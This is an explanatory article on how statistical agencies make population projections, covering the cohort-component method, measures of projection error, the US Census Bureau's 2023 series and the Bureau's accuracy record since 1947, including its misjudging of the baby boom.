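# Official population projections: how statistical agencies make them and how large their errors have been

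## What a population projection is and how one is calculated

A population projection is a calculation of how many people a place will have at future dates, usually by age and sex, if births, deaths and migration follow stated assumptions. National statistical agencies, such as the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics and the United States Census Bureau, issue new projections every few years. The United Nations does the same for every country. Governments use the figures to estimate the cost of pensions and to plan schools and hospitals, and companies use them to estimate how many customers of a given age they will have.

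Nearly all of these agencies use the cohort-component method, which projects each age group forward separately. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but choosing the birth, death and migration rates is hard. Most of the argument about projections is over those choices and how much to trust them.

### Estimate, projection and forecast

An estimate is a figure for a past or present population. Agencies calculate it by updating a census with records of births, deaths and migration. A projection is a figure for a future population and depends on assumptions. Both can cover the same date, because a projection's starting population is already a year or more old when the agency publishes it. If the two disagree, the U.S. Census Bureau advises using the estimate.

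Agencies also revise their estimates of past populations. In its yearbooks from 1951 to 1996, the United Nations changed its figure for the world's population in 1950 seventeen times, thirteen of them upward, according to *World Population*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Checking a projection against what happened therefore means comparing it with the latest estimate or with a census, and censuses also miss people.

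A forecast is a projection that someone offers, or uses, as the most likely future. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the US National Research Council's review of world projections, cites the standard demographic dictionary, which describes projections as generally "purely formal" calculations from assumptions. The dictionary calls a projection a forecast when its assumptions give a realistic picture of the probable future. *Beyond Six Billion* also notes that some demographers avoid the word "forecast" because it suggests more confidence than they have.

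*Forecasts and projections*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, distinguishes the two terms differently. It says that a projection continues past trends, while a forecast also takes planned policy changes into account. By that definition, a forecast of the British population would have to allow for an announced tightening of visa rules, for example, but a projection would not, even if the statisticians who made it thought its result likely.

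### The dispute over the word "error"

In the strict sense of the word, a projection is a conditional statement about the population that would result from a given set of rates. It remains true even if the actual rates turn out differently, so only an arithmetic error could make it false.

Agencies rely on this interpretation. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) released its latest projections in April 2026, it wrote that they "are not forecasts" and asked people not to use them as predictions of specific outcomes. In the same release, it recommended them as the basis for fiscal projections and for estimating future demand for health and education services and the cost of state pensions. But a treasury that uses a projection to estimate pension costs presumably expects the population it shows. Journalists often drop the distinction. Reuters' *UK lowers population growth estimate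 as immigration slows* reported that the population "is likely to grow" to 71.0 million by mid-2034, where the ONS had used the word "projected".

Demographers who study accuracy have long objected to the distinction agencies draw between projections and forecasts. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on population forecasting, call the distinction false. An agency could calculate any number of projections, but it publishes a handful and treats one as central. They argue that it could only choose that one because it thinks it the most likely, a point they credit to the demographer Harold Dorn, who made it in 1950. They apply the same reasoning to the high and low variants, the alternative projections that agencies publish beside the main series. Users take these as the limits of what could plausibly happen, whatever the accompanying notes say, and Ahlburg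 and Lutz see no reason to publish them except to show those limits.

The ONS relied on a judgement about what is likely to happen when it set its migration assumption in 2026, even though it calls the result a projection. It started from a ten-year average but left out the years to mid-2022, mid-2023 and mid-2024, because it judged that short-term factors had made migration unusually high. It said the resulting figure was more representative of prevailing trends and closer to what its experts thought plausible.

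*The ONS is too optimistic about the UK's demographic prospects*, a Social Market Foundation commentary from January 2025, makes a harsher version of the complaint, accusing the ONS of using the word "projection" to avoid serious scrutiny. It gives no evidence about motive, and its writer's own consulting firm supplies rival forecasts to clients. *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (Keyfitz, 1984) gives a kinder explanation. No agency can take responsibility for describing the future before it occurs, yet the public needs numbers. This leads to a "division of responsibility" in which the agency is responsible only for working out its assumptions, and the user is responsible for treating the result as a forecast.

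Keyfitz wrote in 1981 that demographers are no more to blame for misjudging the population twenty years ahead than geologists are for failing to announce an earthquake. But he thought demographers owe the public a warning of how large their errors are likely to be. Keilman and Mazzuco (2020), in *Introduction*, quote this passage with approval.

Some published projections are purely conditional. The ONS publishes a variant that assumes zero net migration, and nobody would call it a failed forecast because migrants kept arriving. It seems fair to judge the main series as a forecast, however, because the agency chooses it with plausibility in mind and recommends it for planning. The Census Bureau's working paper *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* evaluates the "preferred" middle series because the Bureau considers it the most likely.

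Evaluators define projection error as the projected value minus the later estimate or count, so a positive error means the projection was too high. Careful demographers can still make large errors, and anyone who relied on those projections planned for the wrong number of people.

### The cohort-component method

Every projection of this kind rests on an identity, the balancing equation:

**P(t) = P(t−1) + births − deaths + net migration**

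P(t) is the population at the end of a period and P(t−1) the population at its start. Net migration is the number of people who move in minus the number who move out. Births minus deaths is natural change, which is the only way the population of the world as a whole changes, as *Human Extinction* (2025) points out. In the ONS projection for the decade to mid-2034, for example, the United Kingdom starts with 69.28 million people. Adding 6.40 million births and 7.28 million immigrants, then subtracting 6.85 million deaths and 5.10 million emigrants, gives 71.01 million.

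The equation alone does not yield those births and deaths. They depend on how old people are: a town of pensioners and a town of young couples can have the same population and entirely different futures. Hence the cohort-component method, which applies the equation to each age group of each sex. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are fertility, mortality and migration. One round of the calculation goes like this:

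1. Start with the base population, meaning the estimated number of people of each age and sex on a given date.
2. Multiply each group by the share of its members who will survive the period, and move the survivors up to the next age group. In the example that O'Neill, Balk and colleagues (2001), in *A Guide to Global Population Projections*, give, the women aged 20–25 in 2005 are the women aged 15–20 in 2000 times their chance of surviving those five years.
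3. Add net migrants at the ages at which they come and go.
4. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age and add up the births. Divide the babies into boys and girls, typically at 105 or 106 boys for every 100 girls, and subtract those who die in infancy. The rest form the new youngest group.

The result becomes the starting population for the next round. The Census Bureau projects the national population one year at a time, while long-range world projections commonly use five-year steps. Agencies usually summarise birth rates as the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and the birth rate at each age stayed at a given year's level.

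Cannan, an English economist, first proposed this procedure in 1895. The American demographer Pascal Whelpton reintroduced it in 1936, and in the 1940s he and his colleague Warren Thompson worked with the Census Bureau on its early national projections. Patrick Leslie gave the procedure mathematical form in 1945. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that he put the fertility and survival rates into one matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying the number of people in each age group by the matrix gives the numbers for the next period. Before the mid-twentieth century, the few people who projected the world's population mostly extended its overall growth rate.

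Critics have complained that the method is bookkeeping, in which population changes do not automatically affect the assumed rates of birth, death and migration. Keilman and Mazzuco give the example of a country whose population grows quickly. Crowding might eventually lower its birth rate or lead people to emigrate, but the calculation does not produce these effects by itself. Similarly, a long period of more deaths than births might lead a government to pay families to have children. Forecasters can build such effects into their assumptions, but most do not. Statistics Norway does so by letting future immigration depend partly on how many migrants already live in the country. O'Neill and colleagues accept the bookkeeping and attribute the uncertainty to the base data and the assumed rates. The criticism fits within their account, since omitting a feedback makes an assumed rate wrong.

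### A worked example

Suppose an imaginary country's female population is projected in steps of 20 years. It starts with 100,000 women and girls aged 0–19, 90,000 aged 20–39, 80,000 aged 40–59 and 70,000 aged 60 and over. In each step, 99% of the youngest group survive into the next age group, as do 98% of those aged 20–39 and 90% of those aged 40–59. Of those already 60 and over, 40% are still alive 20 years later. Women aged 20–39 at the start of a step have, on average, 0.80 daughters who survive to its end, and 5,000 female migrants join the 20–39 group in every step.

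In the first step, the new 0–19 group is 90 × 0.80 = 72. The new 20–39 group is 100 × 0.99 plus 5 migrants, or 104. The new 40–59 group is 90 × 0.98 = 88.2. The new oldest group is 100, made up of 80 × 0.90 = 72 women newly past 60 and 70 × 0.40 = 28 who were already past it.

| Age | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| 20–39 | 90.0 | 104.0 | 76.3 |
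| 40–59 | 80.0 | 88.2 | 101.9 |
| 60 and over | 70.0 | 100.0 | 119.4 |
| All women | 340.0 | 364.2 | 380.8 |

The first step satisfies the balancing equation. Deaths among the original women total 52.8, so 340 + 72 − 52.8 + 5 = 364.2.

The population in this table grows for 40 years even though women, with 0.80 surviving daughters each, are not replacing themselves. Births rise in the second step because the 100 girls in the starting population have grown up, and there are now 104 potential mothers instead of 90. Demographers call this effect momentum. It eventually runs out, and in a third step the total falls to 362.6 with no change in any rate. O'Neill and colleagues describe a United Nations calculation in which fertility everywhere dropped immediately to replacement level in 1995, and the world population still rose from 5.7 billion to 7.4 billion by 2025.

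Now suppose that the agency has fertility wrong and women actually have 0.70 surviving daughters, while everything else goes as assumed. After 40 years the true total is 361.5, so the projection of 380.8 is 5.3% too high. The projection is about 14% too high at ages 0–19 and about 13% too high at 20–39. It is exact above 40, because every woman over 40 was either alive at the start or among the migrants, whose number the agency had right. A ministry using the projection would have built far too many classrooms, but the projected number of pensioners would still be correct.

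The 5.3% error is modest, but the agency projected growth of 40.8 thousand and the country grew by 21.5 thousand, so projected growth was nearly twice the actual growth. The error would grow in a third step because the projection would have both too many mothers and too many daughters per mother, and its 0–19 group would be 29% too high.

### Measuring error across many projections

To judge an agency's record, evaluators have to average the errors of many projections, and different kinds of average measure different things. Suppose an agency projected populations of 202,000, 194,000, 204,000 and 212,000 for four towns, and each town turned out to have 200,000 people at the next census. The percentage errors are +1, −3, +2 and +6.

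The mean percentage error averages the errors with their signs included, which gives (1 − 3 + 2 + 6) ÷ 4 = +1.5%. It measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. It is a poor guide to the size of the errors, since +10% and −10% average to zero.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the errors without their signs, which gives (1 + 3 + 2 + 6) ÷ 4 = 3.0%. It is the usual measure of how far off projections typically are.

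The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. Here the squared errors are 1, 9, 4 and 36, which average 12.5, so the root mean squared error is about 3.5%. It exceeds the MAPE because squaring gives the 6% error extra weight. If all four towns had been off by 3%, both measures would have been 3.0%. The root mean squared error suits a user for whom one large error does more damage than several small ones. Evaluators also calculate it in people or births instead of percentages. A few very large errors can distort any of these averages, especially across many small areas.

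Studies of U.S. projections repeatedly use another measure of error, the projected average annual growth rate minus the actual one. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* favors this measure over percentage error, which takes no account of whether the projection ran for five years or thirty and mixes mistakes about the future with mistakes about the base population. Suppose a country grows from 50 million people to 54.5 million in ten years, or about 0.86% a year. A projection that assumed 0.6% would have been too low by about 0.26 percentage points a year.

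None of these figures shows whether an error is large for the difficulty of the task, so evaluators compare the projection with a naive benchmark, a forecast that holds the latest rate constant. In the same invented country, suppose the population was growing at 1% a year when the agency made its projection. Continued growth at 1% gives 55.2 million after ten years, 1.3% too high. The agency expected growth to slow to 0.6% and projected 53.1 million, 2.6% too low. Growth did slow, but by less than the agency expected, so the constant-rate forecast was closer.

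If an agency's projection turns out less accurate than one that assumes a constant growth rate, the cause may be bad luck. If this happens repeatedly, the agency's judgement about where rates are heading is making its projections less accurate. Even then, the agency need not give up the cohort-component method, because a constant growth rate gives only a total, not the number of 80-year-olds, for example. The same comparison can be made within the method, by checking whether the agency's assumption about births or deaths was more accurate than holding that rate constant.

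### Four sources of error

If the arithmetic is correct, errors in a cohort-component projection can come from the base population, fertility, mortality or migration. Each produces a different pattern of error by age. The table below changes one of these at a time for the imaginary country and shows how far off the 40-year projection would be. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table is useful mainly for comparing which ages they affect.

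| What was really true | 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60 and over | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base population: 95 girls aged 0–19 at the start, not 100 | +5.0% | 0 | +5.0% | 0 | +2.4% |
| Fertility: 0.70 surviving daughters, not 0.80 | +14.3% | +13.2% | 0 | 0 | +5.3% |
| Mortality: 0.45 of women over 60 survive a step, not 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2% | −1.7% |
| Migration: 10 migrants a step, not 5 | −4.6% | −6.2% | −4.6% | 0 | −3.5% |

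An error in the base population affects a projection from the start. It moves up the ages with the cohort it belongs to and recurs among that cohort's children, which is why the surplus girls in the starting population appear 40 years later both as women aged 40–59 and as their daughters. Over short horizons, base errors can be the main problem, since births and deaths have had little time to depart from what the agency assumed. *World Population*, citing the National Research Council's review, reports that they were the largest component of error in past short-term projections. They also occur in rich countries with regular censuses. The 1980 census showed that the Census Bureau's estimates had fallen about 5 million short by the end of the decade, and the projections it had based on 1972, 1974 and 1976 were off by roughly 1, 2 and 3 million in their first year for that reason alone.

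Errors in projected fertility first affect the number of newborns, then reach older ages as those children grow up. For the first 20 years they affect only the number of children, but after that they also begin to change the number of mothers. O'Neill and colleagues observe that uncertainty grows substantially beyond 30 or 40 years, when most of the population will have been born after the projection began.

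Wrong mortality assumptions mainly affect the projected number of old people, because most deaths occur at old ages. Death rates usually change slowly, so the effect on the total population tends to be small, but the error at old ages matters to pension funds because they pay benefits to this group.

Migration is the component most affected by politics, because a government can change it within a year or two by changing the law. Migrants are also mostly young adults who later have children in their new country, so a projection that underestimates immigration also underestimates later births, as the last row of the table shows.

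In practice all four errors occur together, and they can offset one another. O'Neill and colleagues compared the United Nations and Census Bureau projections for Nigeria made in the late 1990s and found almost the same totals. The two organizations disagreed widely about both fertility and mortality, but the differences canceled out. At least one of the projections would therefore have a large error in some component, even if its total turned out to be close.

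## The United States projections of 2023: age, sex, nativity and immigration

The Census Bureau released its current national projections in November 2023. They run to 2100 and consist of a main series and three alternatives, with high, low and zero immigration. The Bureau breaks the population down by age, sex and nativity (whether people were born in the United States or abroad), and up to 2060 also by race and Hispanic origin. *2023 National Population Projections* (Johnson 2024), a slide presentation by the head of the Bureau's projections branch, describes the method as that of the previous series, from 2017, with minor changes and newer data.

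The Census Bureau's *Methodology*, which lists the technical statements behind each series, has no entry later than 2023. The Bureau has published newer figures for the United States in its International Database, which covers more than 200 countries. The Census Bureau (2025) revised those figures in December 2025 and again in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026). The Census Bureau's *International Database* explains that the database gives population by age and sex only, so anyone who needs nativity or race still has to use the 2023 series.

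### The base population and deaths

The projections start from the Census Bureau's estimate of the population on July 1, 2022. The Bureau's *2023 National Population Projections Datasets* confirms this date, although one of Johnson's slides gives July 2016, the starting point of the 2017 series. The estimate does not include nativity, so the Bureau adds it from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. This assumes that the survey's foreign-born share at each age is correct. An error in that share would not change the starting total, but it would affect later years because the Bureau applies different birth, death and emigration rates to native-born and foreign-born people.

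The Bureau projects deaths using death certificates from 1990 to 2019. States collect these certificates and have not all recorded the same information. Hispanic origin has appeared on every state's certificates only since 1990, and some states did not adopt the current race categories until 2018. Presumably for this reason, the Bureau sorts the deaths into three broad groups. The first combines non-Hispanic white people with Asians and Pacific Islanders, the second combines non-Hispanic Black people with American Indians and Alaska Natives, and the third is Hispanic people of any race.

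The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Project life expectancy at birth for each sex as far as 2123. Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live at a given year's death rates.
2. Use the result to choose among model life tables. These are standard schedules of death rates by age, each of which corresponds to a particular life expectancy. The Bureau needs them because life expectancy is a single number and the projection requires a death rate at every age.
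3. Project the death rates for each year to 2100 and convert them into the survival shares that the cohort-component method applies to each age group.

The method assumes that the past thirty years of change are a good guide to the next eighty, and that the populations within each broad group will see similar trends. The Congressional Research Service's *Slower Population Growth, Economic Growth, and U.S. Fiscal Prospects* (2024) notes that gains in longevity have been uneven in recent decades, which could change the age structure later.

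The death data stop at 2019, which keeps the COVID-19 pandemic out of the mortality trend. The birth data run to 2020, so the Bureau could probably have used deaths from 2020 as well. When the projections came out, Johnson said the Bureau expected the rise in mortality to be short-term. The projection still correctly excludes the people who died in the pandemic, because its base population dates from mid-2022.

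### Births and the convergence assumption

The Bureau uses births from 1990 to 2020 to calculate birth rates for women at each year of age from 14 to 54, separately for six groups. The three foreign-born groups are Hispanic women, non-Hispanic Asian and Pacific Islander women, and other non-Hispanic women. The three native-born groups are Asian and Pacific Islander women, white women, and women of other races. The Bureau assumes that the rates of all six groups will converge on the average for native-born white women by 2123. It uses a further set of rules to assign a race to the projected babies.

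Immigrants have had more children than native-born Americans, so it makes sense to project their fertility separately. The Census Bureau's *New Population Projections Account for Differences in Fertility* (2015) put the total fertility rate in 2014 at 2.59 for foreign-born women, 1.71 for native-born women and 1.85 for all women. A projection that used a single rate for all women would miss any change in births caused by a change in the share of mothers born abroad.

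Support for convergence a century ahead is harder to find. Johnson's slides assume it without offering evidence. There is some evidence that the fertility gap between immigrants and natives is narrowing. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Immigrant and Native-Born Fertility, 2008 to 2018* found that the birth rate of immigrant women aged 15 to 50 fell by about 15 births per thousand over that decade, a larger fall than among native-born women. The Center campaigns for lower immigration, but it used government survey data. However, the decade began with a deep recession, which may have affected immigrants more.

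Even if convergence is happening, thirty years of birth data cannot show that it will finish in 2123. If the gap in 2020 was still 0.88 children, as in 2014, and closes in a straight line by 2123, it would be 0.54 in 2060 and 0.20 in 2100, so the groups would still differ when the projection ends. Choosing such a distant date has the practical advantage of keeping rates over the next few decades close to today's. But if immigrants' birth rates keep falling as they did after 2008, the Bureau will have projected too many births.

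That mistake would be fairly small for the country as a whole, because most mothers are native-born. If immigrant fertility had dropped to the native-born level in 2014, the national rate would have fallen by about 8%, from 1.85 to 1.71. The Center for Immigration Studies' *The Fertility of Immigrants and Natives in the United States, 2023*, which uses later data, also describes the effect of immigrants on the national rate as quite modest.

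The level at which the groups converge matters more. Every group's birth rate is assumed to converge to that of native-born white women, so an error in that rate eventually affects nearly all births. The assumption also requires any group with a lower rate to start having more children, and it is not obvious why that would happen. Native-born white women are a convenient reference group because there are so many of them, but that is no reason to expect other groups to reach the same rate.

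### Four kinds of migration

The Bureau projects international migration in four parts: immigration of foreign-born people, emigration of foreign-born people, emigration of native-born Americans, and movement to and from Puerto Rico.

The Census Bureau bases its projection of foreign-born immigration on the populations of six regions that make up the world outside the United States: Mexico; the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean; Europe, Canada and Oceania; Asia; sub-Saharan Africa; and the Near East and North Africa. For each region, it calculates an emigration rate by dividing past immigration to the United States by the region's population. The immigration figures come from the censuses of 1990 and 2000 and the surveys of 2001 to 2019. The Bureau extends the rate into the future with a power function, *a* × *t*^*b*, where *t* is time, and multiplies the projected rate by the region's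 projected population.

The Bureau projects immigration by applying migration rates to the projected populations of the regions immigrants leave. This is more informative than extending the number of immigrants directly, because it allows for growth or shrinkage in those populations. If a region has 1 billion people and one in every thousand moves to the United States each year, a million immigrants arrive annually. If its population grows to 1.5 billion and the rate stays the same, the number rises to 1.5 million. A projection for the United States therefore depends partly on how many children the Bureau expects people in Africa and Asia to have.

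American immigration law affects the projections only through its effect on past rates. The Census Bureau wrote in *A Changing Nation*, a report on the 2017 series, that it makes "no attempt to predict future policy or economic cycles". The Congressional Research Service notes that future immigration will probably depend on both, as well as on conditions abroad. The Bureau also assumes that immigrants in every future year will have the same mix of characteristics as those in the surveys of 2015 to 2019.

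The Bureau uses a residual method to estimate how many foreign-born people leave the country. It takes the foreign-born population in one survey, adds the immigrants who arrived before a later survey and subtracts deaths. If the foreign-born population in the later survey is smaller than this total, the Bureau assumes that the missing people emigrated. For example, if the first survey showed 1,000 foreign-born people, 100 arrived, 20 died and the later survey showed 1,050, the Bureau would estimate that 30 had left.

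This method is prone to error because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. If the second survey had missed 10 of its 1,060 people, the true number of emigrants would be 20, and the estimate would be 50% too high. The Bureau tries to reduce such errors by averaging six rates from different combinations of survey years. Johnson reports that staff still worried that the rates were too high for a long-term assumption, so they averaged them with the rates from the 2017 series. This lowered projected emigration and so raised the projected population. The final rates differ by age, sex, Hispanic origin and whether a person arrived within the past ten years, but they stay the same in every year to 2100.

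The other two parts are simpler. The Bureau assumes that net emigration by native-born Americans stays at its estimated 2022 level every year. For Puerto Rico, whose residents are not part of the national total, it takes net migration from the International Database.

### What the Bureau projected

The main series starts with 333.3 million people in 2022. According to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Projected to Begin Declining in Second Half of Century* (2023), the population peaks at nearly 370 million in 2080 and falls to 366 million in 2100, 9.7% above the 2022 figure. The Congressional Research Service calculates that growth averaged 1% a year from 1977 to 2008 and 0.5% from 2009 to 2022. In the projection, annual growth halves again to 0.25% by 2038.

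The Bureau expects deaths to exceed births in every year from 2038, so any growth from then on has to come from immigration. Among the alternative scenarios, the high scenario raises foreign-born immigration by 50%, the low scenario reduces it, and the zero scenario stops it.

| Immigration | Population in 2060 (millions) | Population in 2100 (millions) | Deaths first exceed births | Aged 65 and over in 2100 | Foreign-born in 2100 |
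|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 397.0 | 435.3 | 2042 | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Main series | 364.3 | 365.6 | 2038 | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Low | 342.5 | 319.0 | 2036 | 30.6% | 14.9% |
| Zero | 299.0 | 226.0 | 2033 | 35.6% | 0.3% |

The main series has 139.6 million more people in 2100 than the zero scenario. These are immigrants who arrive after 2022 and their descendants, and they make up 38% of the main series by then. The high scenario adds half as many people, 69.7 million, to the main series. The effect is proportional to immigration because the birth, death and emigration rates are the same in every scenario. Each 10% change in immigration, if it lasts for the whole period, therefore changes the 2100 total by about 14 million.

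By the same arithmetic, the low scenario seems to cut immigration by less than Johnson describes. Johnson gives the cut as roughly half, between 40% and 50% depending on the year. But the scenario has 46.6 million fewer people in 2100 than the main series. That difference is one third of 139.6 million, which suggests a cut of one third. The low scenario would then divide immigration by 1.5, whereas the high scenario multiplies it by 1.5. Johnson's percentages may refer to net immigration, which would fall by more than a third because foreign-born people already in the country continue to leave.

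The population gets older in every scenario. In 2022, 17.3% of Americans were 65 or over and 21.7% were under 18. In the main series, the older group begins to outnumber the younger in 2029, and changing immigration moves that date by only a year either way. This projection is fairly safe because everyone who will be over 65 in 2029 was already at least 58 in 2022, and most of the children had been born. The median age rises from 38.9 in 2022 to 47.9 in 2100, and the share of people aged 85 and over rises from 2% to 7%. The figures for 2100 are much less certain, since almost everyone under 78 that year will have been born after the projection began.

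### Why the scenarios understate the uncertainty

According to the Bureau's press release, the 2100 population could vary by as much as 209 million, from 226 to 435 million, depending on immigration. The lowest figure comes from a scenario in which no immigrants arrive for more than seventy years, which the Bureau calls "largely illustrative". The low and high immigration scenarios are 116 million apart. The Bureau does not attach a probability to either range, and it uses the same birth and death rates in every scenario.

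Johnson told Texas Public Radio's *An older, more Hispanic America* (2023) that the scenarios vary only immigration because fertility and mortality can change in predictable ways, while immigration depends on many things that are very difficult to predict in the long run. Varying immigration alone also shows its effect, which a scenario that changed several things at once could not do. Readers go wrong if they take the scenarios as the limits of what is likely.

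The Bureau's revisions show how far off those limits can be. The table uses figures from Johnson's slides to give the growth projected between 2022 and 2060 in the 2017 and 2023 series.

| Immigration | 2017 series (millions) | 2023 series (millions) | Change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +104.9 | +63.7 | −41.2 |
| Main series | +67.1 | +31.0 | −36.1 |
| Low | +41.9 | +9.2 | −32.7 |
| Zero | −8.5 | −34.3 | −25.8 |

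The Bureau cut projected growth by more than half between its 2017 and 2023 projections. The 2023 main series has less growth than the 2017 low scenario, so a planner who had treated the 2017 low and high scenarios as reasonable limits would not have allowed for it. The 2017 main series also has more growth than the 2023 high scenario.

Most of that revision cannot have come from immigration, because the two zero scenarios both assume no foreign-born immigration and still differ by 25.8 million. The comparison is rough, since immigration stops about six years earlier in the 2017 version, but it suggests that much of the revision came from changes in births, deaths, emigration and the base population, all of which the scenarios hold fixed.

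Fertility is probably the most serious omission. *US territories face population collapse by 2100* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that births per thousand American women aged 15 to 44 fell from 69.5 in 2007 to 53.1 in 2025, a drop of nearly a quarter. In the worked example of the imaginary country, the 40-year projection was 5.3% too high when fertility was one eighth lower than the agency assumed. The same percentage error in the Bureau's figure for 2060 would be about 18 million people, not much less than the 22 million gap between the main series and the low scenario. This is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the United States has a different age structure from the imaginary country.

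The scenarios understate uncertainty most clearly for children. The share of the population under 18 in 2100 ranges only from 15.8% to 17.0% between the low and high scenarios, because every scenario uses the same birth rates. Yet none of these children have been born, and neither have most of their parents.

The Bureau has treated uncertainty more broadly in the past. *Methodology and Assumptions for the Population Projections of the United States*, its working paper for the series that ran from 1999 to 2100, used high and low variants to reflect the uncertainty of its assumptions. Other agencies' projections give some idea of the uncertainty that the 2023 series leaves out. In *Population Projections*, an analysis for the Concord Coalition, a fiscal-policy group, Robinson compared the Bureau's main series with the projections of the Congressional Budget Office and the Social Security Administration.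 The three cover nearly the same population but assume different fertility, life expectancy and immigration. In 2023 there were 3.3 people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over. The three agencies' projections of this ratio for 2100 range from 1.8 to 2.3. Robinson calculates that a payroll tax that covered all Social Security and Medicare benefits in 2023 would cover between 55% and 70% of them in 2100.

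Even immigration changes more smoothly in the scenarios than in reality. Each scenario keeps immigration above or below the main series throughout, whereas net international migration fell from 2.7 million to 1.3 million in a single year, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Henderson (2026), in *In a historic first, US population could shrink this year*, reports an analysis in which the population could start to fall in 2026, more than fifty years earlier than in the main series.

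## The United States record since 1947: the baby boom, immigration and the constant-rate test

The Census Bureau has published national projections since the 1940s, so many can be compared with what happened. Its largest early errors came from failing to foresee the start and later the end of the baby boom, the period of high birth rates from 1946 to 1964.

Tammany Mulder of the Bureau's population division measured these errors in *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* (2002), the Bureau's first comprehensive review of its own record. Mulder compared 17 series, with base years from 1947 to 1994, against the Bureau's population estimates up to 1999. For the 12 series with base years from 1963 onward, Mulder also compared births, deaths and net immigration. The comparisons cover horizons of up to twenty years.

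The seventeen series provide less evidence than they seem to, because they overlap and only ten are old enough to have a twenty-year error. The fall in births after 1957 contributes to the errors of every series from the following fifteen years. For the eight series with base years from 1953 to 1972, the Bureau published four alternatives without naming a middle projection, so Mulder averaged the middle two. Some of the largest errors in the record are therefore errors in averages that the Bureau never published as its main series, although each average lies between two series that it did publish.

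### Growth rates and population totals

Mulder's main measure is the population growth rate in a single year. The table shows the root mean squared error in that rate, in percentage points, at four horizons, first for the Bureau and then for a naive benchmark that assumes growth stayed at its base-year rate. The last two columns give the Bureau's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the growth rate and for the size of the population.

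| Horizon | Growth-rate error, Bureau | Growth-rate error, constant growth | MAPE, growth rate | MAPE, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.30 | 0.18 | 15.0% | 0.97% |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.30 | 26.9% | 2.04% |
| 15 years | 0.39 | 0.38 | 34.9% | 2.96% |
| 20 years | 0.43 | 0.46 | 37.8% | 4.75% |

A percentage error in the growth rate is different from a percentage error in the population, but the two are easily confused. If a population grows by 1.0% a year and an agency projects 1.3%, the projected growth rate is 30% too high, but after five years the projected population is only 1.5% too high. Reading Mulder's 15% as an error in the number of Americans would exaggerate the error by a factor of about fifteen.

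The population errors are still large in absolute terms, with a root mean squared error of 2.6 million people at five years and 13.2 million at twenty. On average, the Bureau's totals were 0.65% too low after five years and 2.7% too high after twenty.

At five years, the Bureau's growth-rate error was two thirds larger than that of the constant-growth benchmark. At twenty years the Bureau was slightly more accurate on average, but the result depended heavily on when the projections were made. Over their first twenty years, the series of 1953, 1955 and 1957 all beat the benchmark, while all seven series from 1963 to 1976 did worse. In the 1950s, holding growth constant meant assuming that the baby boom would continue. By the mid-1960s growth had slowed, and the new lower rate predicted growth over the next two decades well.

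Across all series and horizons, the constant-growth benchmark was more accurate than the Bureau's projections in 32 of 51 comparisons. In about half of the 51, the two methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In the first five years, the Bureau's projections were at least as accurate as the benchmark in 8 of the 17 series.

### The baby boom and its end

Mulder's figures for births, deaths and immigration show where the errors came from. The last two columns of this table give root mean squared errors, in thousands of people a year, for projections ten years ahead.

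| Component | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Bureau, 10 years | Benchmark, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births (MAPE) | 13.9% | 28.3% | 26.8% | 1,153 | 495 |
| Deaths (MAPE) | 5.1% | 8.7% | 12.2% | 200 | 151 |
| Net immigration (mean percentage error) | −20.8% | −36.5% | −50.2% | 322 | 244 |

Immigration projections had the largest percentage errors, but births added more error to the population totals because there were far more births than immigrants. Ten years ahead, the typical error in births was more than a million a year, over three times the error in immigration.

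In 1945, American women aged 15 to 44 had 85.9 births per thousand. The rate jumped to 101.9 in 1946 and peaked at 122.7 in 1957. The 1947 series came early in this rise, and by its fifth year the population was growing about twice as fast as the Bureau had projected. The 1949 series was almost as inaccurate by its tenth year. The projections then improved as birth rates stayed high. The 1957 series was the best of the early ones, with an average error of 2% in the growth rate over its first five years.

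The birth rate peaked in 1957 and then fell until 1976, when it reached 65.2 per thousand, little more than half its peak. The projected growth rate in the 1957 series was 48% too high by the tenth year and 84% too high by the twentieth.

The Bureau continued to project far too many births until the early 1970s, despite having seen the first few years of this decline.

| Base year | Births, 5 years | Births, 10 years | Births, 15 years | Population, average over 20 years |
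|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | +20.8% | +56.9% | +65.9% | +3.0% |
| 1966 | +24.7% | +62.0% | +57.2% | +3.8% |
| 1969 | +28.1% | +31.7% | +36.4% | +1.4% |
| 1970 | +43.0% | +42.6% | +41.1% | +2.6% |
| 1972 | +21.1% | +23.4% | +20.0% | +0.1% |
| 1974 | +8.5% | +13.3% | +1.8% | −2.0% |
| 1976 | +4.3% | +6.8% | −4.3% | −2.7% |

The method partly explains why. For these series the Bureau projected cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given period would have in their lifetimes. It relied on surveys that asked women how many children they expected, and on theories such as a return to replacement-level fertility. It then used past birth rates to project the ages at which women would have those children. If women expected three children and had so far had one, the method implied many births were still to come, so a fall in current births could look like a delay.

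The Bureau's 1966 series projected a recovery in births that did not happen. Births stayed close to their 1966 level over the next five years, so repeating the 1966 number would have given an error of about 85,000 a year, compared with 575,000 for the Bureau's projection.

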